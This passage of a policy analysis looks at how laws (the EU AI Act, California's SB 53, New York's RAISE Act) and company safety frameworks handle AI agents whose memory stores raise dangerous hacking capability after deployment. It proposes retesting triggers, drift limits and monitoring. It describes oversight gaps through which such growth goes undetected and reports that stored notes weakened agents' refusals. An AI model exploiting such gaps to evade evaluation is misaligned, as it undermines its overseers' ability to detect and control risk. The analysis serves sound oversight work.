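With two streams, three orders and four checkpoints after the start, the protocol requires 25 runs of the hacking test, including the one with an empty store but not the controls. A developer can reduce the work by using a smaller test at most checkpoints. The protocol is unnecessary for agents that never keep a store.

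Readers can judge the result only if they know how the developer obtained it. Li and colleagues would have evaluators record the technical set-up, all human help and the total cost. For an agent with a store, the report should also state:

- who or what wrote the store, how many sessions it covers, and whether it was frozen during the test
- what work the agent practised on, in what order, and with what feedback
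- how much time and computing power the agent had for practice and for each test task
- the score at every checkpoint, with its uncertainty, alongside the score with an empty store
- how often the agent read its store, and whether it needed instructions to do so
- whether the testers observed a plateau, and how far any forecast extends beyond the last checkpoint
- which conditions the test left out, such as a store shared between customers, new tools or deliberate steering by an attacker

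## When rules and company policies require a second test

In the opening case, the model's weights are unchanged, but the store has grown for six months and the agent now solves 55% of the hacking tasks instead of 40%. Very little in current law or company policy would clearly require anyone to find this out. Most rules depend on a re-evaluation trigger, an event or amount of change that requires a developer to test again. The usual trigger is something the developer does, such as training a new version, but a store grows through a customer's ordinary work.

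Even when a rule requires a second test, the test can miss the change. If testers repeat the hacking tasks with an empty experience library, the agent will score about 40% again.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity.

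Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

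A provider who documents how a store will grow and affect performance can avoid a second assessment. Without that description, the growth could count as a substantial modification, but only if it affected the system's compliance or purpose. For example, a recruitment assistant that picked up some hacking skill would still be screening applicants and might still meet every requirement, so the change might not count.

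Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that keeps relying on its own mistaken notes has a similar problem, but the article calls for better design rather than a new test. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. This monitoring could reveal that an agent has improved at its job, but would be less likely to reveal a dangerous skill that the job does not use.

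The agent in the opening case probably falls outside these rules. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. Under the 2024 text, the rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the Act as amended may set different dates.

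### The EU code for general-purpose models

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for the most capable ones. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk.

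The Code, published in July 2025, contains the elicitation standard described earlier, which favours testing with a full store if a provider expects customers to use one. A signatory also has to reassess a model and update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. For its most capable models, the signatory has to update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed.

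This rule comes closest of the current ones to covering the opening case, but it is unclear whether it applies. A provider could argue that the model has not changed because its weights are the same, and that the store is part of a customer's system. An official could reply that the Code mentions tools and integration into other systems, which don't change the weights either. In any case, the provider has a duty to act early only if it has grounds to suspect a change.

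A company that builds agents on someone else's model may have none of these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Filling an experience library involves no training, so it generally wouldn't make the company a provider.

### California and New York

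California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

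A store grows without anyone deploying a new version, so the duty to report would probably not arise. A developer could count store growth as a modification in its framework, and would then have to follow its own rule. Stelling and colleagues note that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework never mentions stores, letting them grow is unlikely to violate it.

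New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. California's law also requires an annual review of a developer's safety framework. Such a review might lead a developer to add a rule about experience libraries, but the developer can complete the review without testing any agent.

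### Current company frameworks

Among the three leading developers, Anthropic has the most regular reporting schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has publicly deployed, so a model is reviewed repeatedly even if its weights haven't changed. The report must include evaluations of each model's capabilities, but the policy does not require new evaluations or tests with an experience library like those customers have built up.

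Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A growing experience library would not prompt one, because Anthropic would not have deployed a new model. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although a Risk Report can discuss threats outside these thresholds.

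Google ties new tests more closely to new versions. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, it assesses a model's dangerous capabilities before the first external release. For later versions, it decides whether the model has improved enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google usually checks for such improvements after a round of post-training, but an experience library can grow for months without any post-training.

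Other parts of Google's framework leave more room for experience. Testers try to add suitable scaffolding and other enhancements so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google can also revise its assessments in response to monitoring after release. For risks from misalignment and automated research, its assessment of the remaining risk may allow for later capability improvements. A tester could use any of these provisions to justify a test with a full store, but none requires one.

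Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new deployments. It also covers significant changes to the conditions in which an existing model operates, such as important new features, if those changes make the earlier safety report no longer applicable. Switching on a memory feature could qualify. The memory store's later growth is harder to fit under this rule because it happens gradually, without anyone making a change on a particular day.

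In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on compliance with the Californian and European rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes one review when a model moves from research to use by staff and another when it moves to public release. These checks apply while OpenAI is training a model or moving it to a new stage, but the store in the opening case filled up after the last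 of them.

Vague wording makes all these commitments harder to enforce. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, so outsiders could not predict what a company would do. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that adopted the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

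Stelling and colleagues also note that better scaffolding or new methods of attack may call for stronger safeguards even if a model's own capabilities stay the same. The same reasoning applies to experience libraries. Their assessment predates the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, so its scores do not apply to those versions.

### Earlier rules with a time limit

Some earlier policies would have required a new test in the opening case based on elapsed time alone. They set limits on both time and effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computation.

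The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set intervals for both. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) adopted a similar aim. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy kept the approach but lengthened the interval.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute before a new test | Time before a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
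| Google, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 times | 6 months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed tests of lower quality. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve elicitation. Rushed testing is a drawback of frequent deadlines, because it can underestimate a model even when the model's experience library is empty.

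Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model counted as "notably more capable" and needed a comprehensive assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The policy used calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure those improvements. The rule could apply to existing models as well as new ones. A footnote described the improvements as a broad category and linked to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which includes agents that read from and write to memory.

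So one could reasonably argue that this clause covered experience libraries. It would have applied in month six even if nobody had noticed a change in the agent. But it counted progress in methods across the field, not the experience of a particular agent, so testers could have met the requirement with better prompts and tools without ever seeing a customer's notes.

The 2023 policy also set out what Anthropic would do if a deployed model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. The company would stop deploying the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and add safeguards if it found an emergency. Anthropic expected to rarely have to withdraw a model, because its tests were meant to give a warning well before a model reached the danger level.

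Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this system with regular Risk Reports and public safety goals. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors continue without similar protections, which has little to do with retesting. Under its current framework, Google also has no three-month interval and instead looks for material improvements in new versions.

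A developer that drops a trigger from its framework may also remove a legal duty to test, if the law relies on the developer's own criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software that improves after sale. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it normally has to apply again for a significant change outside the plan.

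For example, a company might sell software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan could allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided each new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. The FDA would approve both the kind of change and the test each version has to pass.

A developer could write a similar plan for an agent, based on the earlier idea of freezing each store after 40 sessions and retesting the agent. If the agent scored above 45% on the hacking tasks, the software would keep the store read-only until the developer added safeguards. The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance works on the same principle but applies to different systems.

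The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary performance. A tumour detector has one intended use, and the manufacturer can test whether it still does that job well. The danger in the opening case is that the agent becomes too good at something only a malicious user would want. A plan to keep the agent performing well at its job could encourage the improvement that makes it dangerous.

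The manufacturer also chooses when to retrain its detector and can test the new version before any hospital uses it. An agent, however, may update its store of experience after every task, using experience that its developer never sees. Customers' stores also differ, so a successful test with one is little evidence about the others. The United States has no agency that can approve a plan for a general-purpose model before sale and keep the model off the market without one, as the FDA can for the detector.

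### Who could notice the change

A requirement to retest an agent when its capabilities change works only if somebody can detect the change. In most deployments, the people who can see the agent's experience library and the people who can test for dangerous capabilities belong to different organisations.

| Who | What they can see | Why they might miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The whole store and the agent's daily work | They have no hacking evaluation and little reason to run one |
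| A developer that hosts the store | The contents, if its contract allows | It may have thousands of stores and promises of privacy to keep |
| A developer whose customer hosts the store | Passages that the agent reads or writes while using the model | It may be unable to keep or combine them |
| An outside evaluator or regulator | Usually the developer's reports | They have no access to customers' stores |

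Anthropic's memory tool leaves the files with the customer, but when Claude opens a note, the text passes through Anthropic's service as part of the model's input. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store data sent through the tool after the model responds. An automatic filter could still check for dangerous requests during a session, but Anthropic could not later reconstruct six months of notes from its own records.

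The customer in the opening case would notice that the agent had become better at finding faults, but would see this as a successful product rather than a safety incident. Even a conscientious security firm would not know that stricter safeguards apply once the agent scores 50% on the developer's private test. Developers also have good reason to keep the test's tasks secret, because an agent that has seen them could store the solutions.

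Developers of models with downloadable weights may see nothing, since customers can run both the model and the store on their own computers. A rule that depends on what the developer knows would hardly ever apply to them.

### Expiry dates and limits on drift

In the Oxford AIGI essay that introduced CodeBot, Barez lists several possible remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed. The list was written for systems whose weights change, but some of the remedies are easier to apply to a store of text than to weights.

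One trigger is a validity horizon, an expiry date for a test result. A developer might certify an agent for 60 days of learning, after which it has to test the agent again or stop the store from growing. This is the simplest trigger to enforce, because nobody has to read the customer's notes to see that the date has passed. But a calendar date is crude. An agent that works all day may change more in a week than an occasional assistant does in a year, so a limit based on the number of sessions would be fairer.

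The cost depends on how many stores the developer tests. With 10,000 customers, testing every store twice a year would take 20,000 runs of the hacking evaluation. If 1% of the stores had made their agents dangerous, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such store. If only one store in 10,000 had, the chance would be about 3%. A developer could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from customers who do security work.

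A drift limit triggers a new test when an agent differs too much from the version that testers examined. Software can measure exactly how much text in an experience library has changed, but this is a poor guide to capability, because a short exploit script may add more to an agent's capability than a thousand notes about table names.

The developer could instead measure drift with a small hacking test, but chance would cause false alarms. Suppose the test has 100 independent tasks and the agent's true success rate stays at 40%. In nearly a quarter of paired runs, the second score would be more than 5 points higher by chance alone. A limit of 5 points would therefore trigger many unnecessary full tests, while a limit of 15 would exceed the company's whole margin. A sensible compromise is to repeat the small test after a suspicious result and run the full evaluation only if the rise persists.

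### Logs, access and privacy

Update logs would record what an agent learned and when. They are easy to keep when the agent's experience is stored as text, and some products already keep them. After an incident, investigators could use a log to determine whether the dangerous skill came from the original model or from later experience. This matters for liability because Oxford AIGI expects continual learning to make harm harder to trace to a particular decision. However, a log doesn't show what the agent can do with its notes, so it is more useful as a record than as a trigger for a second test.

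The essay also suggests separating the parts of a system that learn from the stable parts that carry its safety behaviour. A store outside the model already provides some of this separation. The refusal experiments show its limits, because notes from harmless work made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests even though their weights had not changed.

Evaluators would learn the most from continuous access. Barez describes auditors with ongoing access to the learning system, and regulators who can watch a model's behaviour in real time. Current practice is far from this. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must arrange a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request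 a review of all or part of any other report. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, but not customers' stores, and have 30 days to comment.

Constant monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin reports an overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. OpenAI did not design that system to measure what agents learn from their stores, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much computing power a developer might need.

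Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost for many customers. A store may contain source code, personal data and passwords. According to Anthropic, Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information in its memory files, but customers may want stricter checks. In the opening case, the store could also describe faults that the customer has found but nobody has fixed. An evaluator who collected such stores from many security firms would hold a set of instructions valuable to attackers.

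The customer could remove names, passwords and details of particular systems before sharing a copy, though this might make the notes less useful and lower the agent's score. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the frozen store in a sealed environment, keep only the score, and delete the copy. That protects the customer's notes and the secret test tasks, as long as both sides trust whoever runs the environment.

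An expiry date based on sessions is the best starting point, because it works even when the developer cannot see the store. When the date arrives, the developer can let customers either submit a copy for testing or make the store read-only. Customers doing office work could have long intervals and occasional random checks, while security firms would need shorter intervals.

Such a rule would be easiest to enforce on stores that the developer hosts. If the customer hosts the store, the developer can switch off its own memory tool, but the customer can still paste old notes into the model's input. The developer would need a contract that forbids this and a way to detect it. With downloadable weights, a customer can ignore the expiry date, so the developer has to decide before release how much learning after release its safeguards must allow for.
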